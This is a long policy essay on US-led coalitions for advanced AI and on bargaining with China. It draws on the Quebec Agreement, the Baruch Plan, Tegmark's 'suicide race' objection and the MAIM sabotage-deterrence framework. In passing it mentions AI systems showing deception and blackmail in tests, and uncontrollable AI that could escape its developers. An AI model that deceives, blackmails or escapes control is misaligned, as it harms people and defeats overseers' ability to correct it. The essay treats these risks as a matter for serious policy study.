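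A reader commenting on Forethought's report pointed out that a multilateral project might be unable to keep the technology from spreading, a problem that could outweigh these benefits. Each additional member gives foreign intelligence services more people and sites to target. The Manhattan Project partly supports this worry. The physicist Klaus Fuchs came to the United States with the British mission and gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. However, the American physicist Theodore Hall also passed secrets to Moscow, so excluding the British would not have kept the bomb's design safe.

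### What happened to the Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on August 19, 1943, and within five years Britain had lost most of what the agreement gave it. Besides the promises on using the bomb, the text (reprinted by the International Churchill Society, 2023) barred each country from giving information to anyone else without the other's consent. It also let the US president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war, because the United States was paying for most of the production.

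A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Its members and their technical advisers would share all information with one another. American and British scientists working on the same research problem would also share their results fully. For the design and operation of large plants, however, the committee would approve exchanges case by case, based on what would finish the bomb soonest. Britain therefore had the weakest claim to information about these plants, which was what it would most need to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium later.

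In the talks that led to the Quebec Agreement, Britain cared more about power than about commercial benefits. According to the encyclopedia article *Quebec Agreement*, British officials explained that they wanted cooperation after the war so that Britain would have its own nuclear weapons. Churchill disclaimed any interest in the commercial side.

The partnership worked during the war. About two dozen scientists from the British mission joined the Los Alamos laboratory, and in July 1945 the British representatives on the committee formally consented to using the bomb against Japan. This is the one clear case in which the United States obtained the consent the agreement required. It is weak evidence of how strong the veto was, because British leaders never seriously considered refusing.

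Churchill also obtained assurances about the postwar period. In September 1944, he and Roosevelt initialed a memorandum at Hyde Park that called for full collaboration to continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. In Egypt in February 1945, Churchill read out a proposal for Britain to develop its own bomb after the war, and Roosevelt did not object, according to Hillsdale College's *Atomic Special Relationship*. Roosevelt died two months later, and American officials could not find their copy of the Hyde Park memorandum.

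The historian Simone Turchetti describes a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, that argued for a free exchange of scientific information under a new international regime. US officials decided instead to keep the information secret and build a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

Congress wrote atomic secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The McMahon Act, as it was known after its Senate sponsor, prohibited exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also restricted data on making weapons and producing their fuel, with penalties up to death for disclosures meant to harm the United States. It made no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, and McMahon later told Churchill that the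 act would not have passed if they had.

When leading senators learned of the British veto in 1947, they wanted it removed. In January 1948, Britain agreed to give up the veto and let the United States have more of their jointly controlled uranium, in return for technical cooperation in a few limited areas. Britain had decided a year earlier to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952.

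Full cooperation returned only after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, in November 1957. The Soviet launch of Sputnik a month before had made Washington more eager to pool scientific work with its allies. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act to allow exchanges on weapon design with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July 3, almost twelve years after the act became law. The agreement let them exchange weapon designs but did not restore Britain's veto over American use of nuclear weapons.

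The clearest lesson for an AI partnership is that an ally joining a US project would be safer with a treaty or a statute than with a confidential understanding between leaders. A president can agree to share a technology, but Congress can prohibit the sharing, particularly if it never knew about the agreement. The British case also suggests that an ally does better if it can continue the work alone. Roosevelt's promises to Britain did not protect it in 1946, but its own weapons program made it a useful partner in 1958.

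The case does not show that the United States would break a public agreement that Congress had approved. Britain also had less leverage in 1946 than AI suppliers have now, because its scientists had already done their part and the United States could build bombs without them. American companies still need products and servicing from TSMC and ASML, so the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could respond to a broken promise by restricting supplies. However, Britain was able to build its own bomb about six years after the cutoff, and the American monopoly didn't threaten it in the meantime. An ally excluded from a superintelligence project might never catch up.

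### What Washington has offered so far

Since 2025, the Trump administration has made three offers to other countries on AI. They show which forms of cooperation the government has been willing to offer, but they do not directly test the coalitions Aschenbrenner and Amodei proposed, because none is part of a declared AGI project.

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, offers other countries access to American AI. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centers, models, security measures and applications, and the US government supports the packages it selects with financing and diplomacy. The stated aims are to extend American leadership and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A foreign government takes part essentially as a customer. It gets no say in how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its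 next model, and the exports remain subject to US export controls. If the package includes a data center on its territory, the foreign government gains some leverage, because it can regulate the facility or even seize it in a crisis.

Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains. The State Department launched it in December 2025 under Under Secretary Jacob Helberg, the former commissioner who had said that China was racing toward AGI. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain first signed the declaration with the United States, and India and others joined later. The signatories agree to cooperate on everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centers, and to depend less on suppliers that could coerce them.

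The declaration could bring investment and a more secure place in the industry to a country like Japan, which makes materials and equipment for chip factories, but it doesn't give Japan a vote on frontier AI or guarantee it access to the best models. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign the declaration there, although ASML gives it more leverage than most of the countries that did. Members could in principle use their combined position to demand a say, but Washington organized the group to secure the supply chain, and a threat to withhold supplies would defeat that purpose. Cooperation of this kind was still expanding in November 2026, when Nippon.com published *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*.

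The third offer is the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which the United States and 16 other countries endorsed in October 2026 at a science forum in Kyoto. The text refers throughout to "super intelligence" and, according to Constantin (2026), in *Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"*, never uses the words "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the endorsers did not agree to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

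The countries promised to expand researchers' access to AI tools, data, computing power and laboratories (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). They also backed new ways to fund science and more support for young researchers. Stephen Curry points out in *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold* (2026) that the one-page document contains no specific commitments. A researcher in Poland or Chile may eventually get better tools, but the endorsement gives neither government a guaranteed supply of American computing power, a defined place in the supply chain, or any control over frontier development. Like the foreign collaboration allowed under the Genesis Mission, the endorsement is about using AI for science.

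The list of endorsers is also very different from the coalitions in the essays. It includes Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but also Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. Canada, Australia, France, the Netherlands and Taiwan are absent.

Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in a speech at the United Nations, according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). A weighted vote for a handful of allies would be much narrower than the global control he rejected, but his administration has not offered one.

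## Offering China terms after gaining a lead

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would both start without China and bargain with it after gaining a lead. In roughly the same sequence, both plans have the United States and its allies cut off China's access to advanced chips and laboratory secrets, then use the time they gain to build that lead. Once Beijing sees that it will not catch up, they offer it terms, which grow into a nonproliferation regime.

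Aschenbrenner and Amodei worried about different parts of the first step. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that China could probably make enough chips of its own and could build power plants faster than the United States, so he worried most about the theft of model weights. If China stole the weights of an AI that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence recursion without training anything. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei put chips first, calling the refusal to sell them to China perhaps the most important single measure available. He complained that US policymakers had largely rejected export controls and other simple measures. Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he credited the existing controls with much of the American lead and asked for tighter ones.

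Neither author explains how the US would show China its lead, which would be difficult because the project depends on secrecy. China would need strong evidence before it abandoned its own program, and the best evidence would be a demonstration, such as an AI breaking into a Chinese military network. But a demonstration like that would also show China which defenses to repair and how little time it had left to act.

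### The two offers

Aschenbrenner's offer to China takes up only a few sentences of *Situational Awareness*. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept nonproliferation and safety norms. Aschenbrenner would make the offer once it is clear that the United States will "decisively win", because China would then have no better option than to negotiate. He also hopes that an offer at this point would prevent a last-ditch attack on the American project.

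In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects pressure on China to build gradually. As more countries side with the coalition, its worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off taking the same bargain as everyone else. They would give up competing with democracies in return for receiving all the benefits of AI and not having to fight a stronger opponent. His June 2026 essay describes a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to outsiders, and admits less friendly countries if they meet its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.

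| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Amodei, 2024 | Amodei, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When China could accept | Once an American victory is clear | When isolation makes the bargain attractive | Whenever it meets the coalition's standards |
| What China gives up | Its pursuit of superintelligence, and freedom from outside safety rules | Competition with democracies | AI-powered repression, among other things |
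| What China receives | Noninterference and peaceful benefits | All the benefits of AI, and no fight with a superior foe | Chips, economic benefits and mutual defense |
| Lead required | About two years | A clear advantage, possibly temporary | No figure |

Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ most on China's political system. Aschenbrenner would let the Communist Party go on governing China as it likes. Amodei hopes that democracies will use their superior AI to give people in autocracies information that their governments cannot block, and to help dissidents organize. In January 2026, he also supported giving democracies' intelligence services AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Chinese leaders could accept Aschenbrenner's terms and stay in power, but they would probably expect to lose power gradually under Amodei's.

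Amodei asks for more because he fears that a government with AI police and surveillance would no longer need people to carry out its orders, which could make repression permanent. A deal that left the Party alone could abandon more than a billion people to that system. Aschenbrenner describes the same danger at length, but his offer would do nothing about it inside China. His harsh view of the Party also gives Beijing reason to doubt that Americans who share it would keep a promise not to interfere.

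### How large a lead the plans need

Aschenbrenner values a lead mainly for the time it provides for safety work. He imagines the United States might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or devote a large share of its computing power to alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). A six-month pause would leave it 18 months ahead if it had a two-year lead, but four months behind China if it had a two-month lead. In the second case, he expects the United States would not pause.

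Amodei makes a similar argument about chips. He thinks denying them to autocracies could slow those countries by a few years at most, because they would eventually make their own. Democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. In his June essay, he writes that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He is illustrating what a gap would mean in battle, and does not say that the coalition needs a three-year lead.

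The measured lead in late 2026 seems to be much smaller, perhaps around three months between the best publicly available models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Even nine months would be less than half the lead Aschenbrenner wants.

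Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap, but its figure is consistent with the narrowing Bloomberg reported.

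These percentages are hard to convert into time or military power. If an American model solves 97% of the problems on a test and a Chinese model solves 94%, the Chinese model's score is only about 3% lower, but it fails twice as often. That could matter a lot in a long task where one mistake ruins the result. The test also becomes less useful for measuring the gap between the best models as they approach a perfect score.

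All of these figures compare models that outsiders can use. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the real lead could be larger than the public one. It could also be smaller, since a Chinese company or military laboratory might have a model that nobody outside has tested. Public scores also leave out how many copies of a model each country can run. If two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many automated researchers. China's shortage of chips might therefore matter more in an intelligence recursion than a lag of a few months, which would support Amodei's emphasis on hardware.

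A small lead is also dangerous if AI improves quickly enough. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could then be militarily decisive, because those months might separate human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. The United States could have too little time to make its AI safe, yet be far enough ahead to terrify China. The period in which an American victory was clear but not yet complete might last only weeks, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took almost three years to get from the first American draft to signature.

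### Why Beijing might not believe the offer

Suppose that China accepts Aschenbrenner's terms and stops its program. The United States now has to decide, year after year, whether to keep its word. Let *D* be what it would gain by using its superiority to dominate China, *C* the value it places on China's continued cooperation, and *K* the damage that China could do in response to a betrayal. If the United States considers only its own interests, it will keep the promise as long as

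*C* + *K* > *D*.

As the lead grows, *D* rises, because the leader has more to gain from domination. *K* falls, because China can do less damage. *C* probably falls too, since a country with superintelligence needs less help from others. The promise is therefore least credible when the leader is strongest. The leader also has less reason to make the offer, because it can increasingly take what it would otherwise have to bargain for.

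Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligent military could find China's nuclear submarines, sabotage its missiles with tiny drones, and shoot down any that China launched. In that extreme case, *K* is close to zero, and only American restraint would protect China. Amodei is less sure that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, but he considers the possibility serious enough that democracies should not rely on their own deterrents.

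China would have to trust every future US president as well as the one who signed the agreement, so its independence would depend on American elections. Governments do sometimes show restraint. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its four-year nuclear monopoly, although its arsenal was small at first (about nine bombs in mid-1946). Allies and voters might also object if Washington broke a public promise.

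Aschenbrenner's plan relies on the idea that Beijing might accept even a promise it doubted if the alternative were certain defeat. This works only if China has no third option, but he worries that a losing side would try sabotage while it still could.

A way to bind the winner would solve much of this problem, but neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei proposes one. Aschenbrenner's nonproliferation regime would rest on American military power, which can hold other countries to the rules but not the United States. Amodei would prohibit democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens, and he suggests treating some offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. That last rule could in principle protect China, but he proposes no court or inspectorate that could enforce it against the country with the strongest AI.

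The promised benefits have the same weakness. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The order came shortly after Amodei published an essay on sharing AI's benefits within a coalition. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why China should give up its own program for access that one US department can withdraw.

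A more credible offer would leave China some means of retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did this for the United States and the Soviet Union by limiting missile defenses, so that each remained vulnerable to the other's weapons. An American government with superintelligence could agree not to build defenses against Chinese missiles, or let China keep enough chips to run capable models. Either step would keep *K* high but give up part of the superiority from which both authors want the United States to negotiate.

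### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up under international control. The offer began with the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the State Department published in March. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired the committee responsible for it. A panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer most influenced the report's ideas.

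The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same uranium mines and enrichment plants can serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended to do with them. The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any government operating its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing the ones on its territory. The report left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

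Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it stricter. He wanted punishment for violators to be certain, and the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over it. He also proposed that the world first agree on a system of control, put it into operation and establish the punishments. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and hand over its remaining knowledge.

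This order put most of the early risk on the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors and place its uranium under international control while the United States kept its bombs. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its arsenal and much better information about Soviet targets.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. All countries would sign a ban on making or using atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect. They would have six months to pass laws against violations, and would work out international controls later. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. If this plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would still have had the largest army in Europe and a secret, uninspected bomb program.

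Baruch argued that a country that broke the agreement should not be able to veto its own punishment. The Soviet government expected the United States and its friends to win most votes at the United Nations, so it regarded the veto as its main protection there. Acheson thought Baruch's demand achieved little, because punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would mean war with or without a vote.

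On December 30, 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the talks produced no agreement. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared facilities, which the United States considered far too weak. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

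A different order might not have saved the agreement. Stalin had started a crash program within two weeks of the Hiroshima bombing, and he may have been unwilling to stop on any terms. But his decision shows a problem with Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that China will recognize when it has lost. Stalin expected to close the American lead in 1946, and he was right. Chinese leaders who saw their best models trailing by only a few months would have much more reason to think they could catch up.

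Aschenbrenner takes encouragement from the nuclear nonproliferation bargain, which followed an American lead and which he calls the only path that has been shown to work. The dates fit his account poorly. By the time countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had the bomb. Washington and Moscow had submitted identical drafts of the treaty the year before, because both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty is good evidence that two armed rivals can cooperate to stop the technology from spreading further, but it is not an example of a leader persuading its main rival to stay unarmed.

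### Gibbons on nuclear analogies

Comparisons with nuclear weapons have become so common that they now shape AI policy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that this analogy has become more popular than dozens of others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Her examples include the Commission's recommendation and Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks that analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who controls the technology, how safety works, and how the Manhattan Project framing affects policy. She wants the US government to have more time and space to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

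Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy partly useful for thinking about control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. Both cases show the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage when a government uses it, a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it. Nuclear policy has no equivalent to releasing a powerful, improvable capability to the public.

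This difference makes an offer to China harder to design. Baruch could offer to dispose of every American bomb because the US government owned them all. In a deal on AI, Washington would have to bind private companies, and Beijing would have to stop its own companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. Neither government could recall a model that people around the world had already downloaded. If the United States waited for a clear victory before seeking a nonproliferation agreement, the agreement could come too late for any capability that companies had released by then.

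### Tegmark's objection and Amodei's reply

Baruch and Stalin knew that a bomb would not act against its owner. Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that AGI might, and that the allied lead therefore ends badly whichever country gets there first. He says the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. Neither government would control the AI, so nobody would be in a position to offer China terms.

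Tegmark's argument rests on the claim that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He thinks the entente would make this worse, since an American race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and both countries would then cut corners on safety. He is unimpressed by existing alignment work because, he says, most of it trains models not to say bad things rather than not to want them. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

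Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Each country would set its own safety standards, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and companies could sell any AI that met them. An AGI developer would have to estimate the risk numerically, much as jet engine makers must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Until someone could do this, the standards would prohibit both developing and deploying potentially uncontrollable AGI. The United States and China would adopt these rules out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

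Despite proposing an "entente," Amodei agrees that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and he writes that they have already shown deception and blackmail in tests. He denies only that theory shows disaster to be inevitable, or even probable. In his view, the usual theory wrongly assumes that an AI will pursue a single goal relentlessly, while Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up many humanlike motivations from their training data. This is a reasonable answer to someone who is certain of catastrophe, but it doesn't meet Tegmark's demand for a number, since a system with complicated motivations may be just as hard to certify as one with simple ones.

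Amodei's stronger argument is that AI development can't be stopped. He writes that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies paused. He does not see how anyone could persuade them to stop, given how valuable the technology is and the lack of any way to enforce a halt. He therefore prefers to slow China through chip controls and use the extra years for safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he argued that the United States has to stay ahead partly because a close contest would create pressure to race, but he admitted that his plan for combining a lead with safety "may be futile".

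Amodei's June 2026 essay adds a domestic proposal for mandatory third-party tests of the most powerful models, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He thinks stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI starts to look less like an airplane and more like material for a nuclear weapon.

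These tests would bring Amodei closer to Tegmark, who had suspected that calls for "scaling quickly" might serve companies that want to avoid regulation. But Amodei describes a power over deployment, whereas Tegmark also wants rules for development, because an uncontrollable system could escape before its developer tried to sell it. Enforcing the tests could also shrink the American lead. If an American model failed the test for loss of control and needed six months of repairs, while the best Chinese model was three months behind, the government would have to choose between enforcing its rule and staying ahead. Amodei proposes lengthening the lead through chip controls, but he does not say what the government should do if the controls fail.

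Amodei is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, but he sees some chance that rivals would accept one limit, on biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want mass bioterrorism. The same reasoning could apply to loss of control. A dictator has at least as much to fear from an AI that no one controls as an elected president does, and China could recognize this without first losing the race.

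## The threat of sabotage and the bargain it is meant to produce

Aschenbrenner worries that China might turn to sabotage near the end of a race it was losing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their strategy on the expectation that rivals will act much earlier. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is the former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They hope that the standoff created by the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), will hold until rivals can supervise the development of superintelligence together.

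### Why rivals would act early

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the dilemma the argument starts from. A state that builds superintelligence can overpower its rivals if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Its rivals suffer either way, so they have reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

Making AI safer would not be enough to reassure a rival. If an American company proved to Chinese scientists that its system would always obey its owners, Chinese officials could stop worrying about a runaway AI, but they would have more reason to fear an obedient one under American command. A promise not to attack China would do nothing to prevent an accident. Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference deals only with domination. A settlement would have to cover both dangers to remove the motive for sabotage.

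Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its adversaries in most conflicts, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrent would still work. A "strategic monopoly", or decisive advantage, would remove that deterrent too. A nuclear-armed rival has the strongest reason to take risks when it fears a strategic monopoly.

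They think an intelligence recursion, a term they reserve for fully autonomous AI research, could produce that advantage quickly. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A rival that started a few months behind could be years behind, measured at today's pace, before it had organized a response.

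Hendrycks and colleagues cite the early nuclear age as evidence that governments think this way. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. These cases show that fear of a rival's new weapon can lead people to consider an attack, though the United States did not attack in either case.

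### The escalation ladder

The possible responses form an escalation ladder. A worried state would begin with espionage and could then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centers. Beyond those, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks a last resort and probably unnecessary, because the less severe steps should be enough. Much depends on that judgment because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, the standoff would become very dangerous if missiles were the only option left.

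The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. But nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM would come before the AI project succeeded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes MAIM as preemption and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. The saboteur would not need to identify itself, because a government that expects its project to be sabotaged has reason to hesitate even if it never learns who did it.

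### The case against a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three existing strategies: leaving AI developers alone, asking everyone to stop, and seeking a monopoly. They treat the Commission's recommendation as the leading example of a monopoly strategy. As they describe it, the government uses the Defense Production Act to send chips to a compound in the American desert, where top researchers build superintelligence.

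Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to find a US AGI crash project easily and to see it as a threat. Satellites could observe the compound, and an enemy could attack it before it finished its work. Chinese nationals make up a large part of the field's talent, so excluding them would slow the project, while including them would make secrets harder to keep. Above all, Hendrycks and colleagues think the plan relies on China waiting quietly for the United States either to dominate it or to lose control of the AI.

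The compound is the paper's own addition to the Commission's proposal, which was for contracts with private companies. Those contracts could spread the work over many commercial data centers, so an attacker would have more sites to watch and might not know which one mattered. But China would not need a satellite picture to be alarmed. Unlike the wartime Manhattan Project, whose purpose was hidden from the public and most of Congress, a program that Congress openly funded to race to AGI would have its purpose written into the legislation.

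Hendrycks and colleagues disagree most sharply with Harris and Harris over security. They think a project of this size cannot be protected well enough, however early the planning starts. Building a data center underground, for example, could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could interfere during the extra years. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a crash program cannot be both fast and well protected, and a slow one would defeat its own purpose.

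Their argument also applies to private projects. They describe large technology companies' efforts to build superintelligence as "AI Manhattan Projects" that have already begun. A state program would give a rival that fears these projects good reason for more alarm, because it would add a declared national goal and direct government control. But if Congress rejected the Commission's plan, most of the provocation would remain. To avoid sabotage, Washington would have to restrain American companies as well as itself.

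### Keeping the standoff stable

A state that misread its rival could start a war over an ordinary data center. Most of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would make this less likely.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance. A government that discovered a cyberattack on its training run could then recognize it as a limited response to the AI project, and would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. The paper also recommends that states develop better cyberattacks, so that they have an alternative to bombing. It would place new data centers far from cities, as missile silos were in the Cold War, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

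Inspection would help states tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. From the outside, a data center that serves a consumer chatbot may look much like one training a superintelligence. The owner of a harmless data center would have a reason to let inspectors in, because their report could prevent an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do some of this inspection without revealing trade secrets. They also raise the possibility of joint off-switches, which would let rivals halt a project without attacking it.

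The threat of sabotage requires a red line, an activity that other states will not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja draw it at the intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research. They reject "AGI" as a threshold because it is too vague to guide behavior, but "fully autonomous" has an unclear boundary too. A laboratory where AI does nearly all the work and a person approves each experiment would fall just outside the definition, although it might be only slightly slower. Hendrycks and Khoja accept some ambiguity and expect governments to refine the line in continuing talks. If talks fail, they write, the builder would learn from small acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line.

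The standoff also limits how well a state may protect its own AI projects. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), projects would need enough security to keep their technology from terrorists, but not so much that rival governments couldn't monitor and disrupt them. Hendrycks and colleagues think a company could reach roughly this level anyway, because they consider security against a superpower's spies implausible. They are still asking Washington to accept a weakness that Harris and Harris want it to fix.

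### Description or advice

Hendrycks and colleagues write in their abstract that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers, but in their executive summary they write only that states are "already approaching" such a dynamic. In their answers to common questions, they write that the condition "may soon exist" and that they are not calling for attacks. The accompanying TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, also puts MAIM in the near future. Other writers treat it as a proposal. The Center for AI Safety's own newsletter describes it as a regime that Hendrycks and his co-authors "propose", and *Against racing to AGI* presents it as something they want states to set up.

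Part of the confusion comes from using "MAIM" for two different conditions. In the first, states can sabotage each other's AI projects and have reasons to do so. In the second, each state knows what its rivals will not tolerate, so it holds back. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* combines the two by saying that MAIM "emerges naturally, but requires maintenance". Hendrycks and Khoja separate them more clearly, describing the default as unstructured preemption, which their recommendations would turn into a more stable form of deterrence.

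The evidence that deterrence already exists shows only that a capable state could probably interfere with a training run today. Data centers are vulnerable, laboratories have weak security, and chip supply chains are easy to disrupt. But deterrence also requires the builder to expect interference and change its plans. The paper notes that corporate superintelligence projects are under way, which suggests that the builders had not changed their plans by early 2025.

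What the United States should do depends on whether the standoff already exists. If it does, the United States would mainly have to avoid disturbing it, and the Commission's crash program would be a mistake because sabotage would defeat it. If it does not, the United States would have to help create it by preparing cyberattacks against China and persuading Chinese leaders that it would use them. That policy is much more aggressive, and China could reasonably see it as preparation to slow down a competitor.

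The op-ed in TIME recommends this second policy. It calls on the United States to make clear that any rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation", to expand its cyberattack capabilities, and to watch foreign AI programs more closely. It acknowledges that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would probably respond in the same way to an American project, but it does not advise Washington to limit American projects or open them to inspection, and it never mentions a treaty. A Chinese official who read only the op-ed would find a plan for keeping the American lead.

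### Keeping AI from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues divide nonproliferation, the second part of their strategy, into three kinds of security. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are, using shipment and inventory records and features that let a chip report its location. Information security means protecting model weights from theft. AI security means building models and services that refuse dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order screen those orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues also want a firm rule against publishing the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist, since anyone could then download it.

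An agreement on these rules would be the easiest part of the strategy to negotiate, because every government loses if terrorists can use AI to design a virus or shut down a power grid. The United States and China could both keep their best models, and neither would have to trust the other with superintelligence, so success would be little evidence of whether they could agree to limit themselves. It would still be useful preparation, because a system that can find a smuggled shipment of chips could later help find a hidden data center, and officials who had worked together on smuggling would already know their counterparts.

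Export controls make this cooperation harder. The TIME op-ed justifies tighter controls as a way to keep computing power from "dangerous people", then warns in the next paragraph that Chinese competition could erode the West's advantage in chips. China would have little reason to report where its chips were if the United States might use the information to cut off its supply. Governments could solve this by agreeing to apply chip tracking only to terrorists and small hostile states, but they would have to keep that promise while competing more broadly over AI.

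### Competing without a recursion

The third part, competitiveness, is about becoming stronger without seeking total dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make advanced chips at home, because a war over Taiwan could cut off its supply. They also want its military to adopt AI-enabled weapons and its government to make it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate. They discuss laws for AI agents and ways to limit disruption from automation.

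A state could do all of this without starting a recursion, so the strategy allows ordinary competition to continue. But the two are hard to separate, because factories that make chips for hospitals and drones also make them for automated AI research. A country that followed the advice on competitiveness would therefore be better placed to break the red line later. Domestic chip production would also reduce Taiwan's leverage over an American project.

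### What would follow the standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think the standoff should last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja give it "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify.

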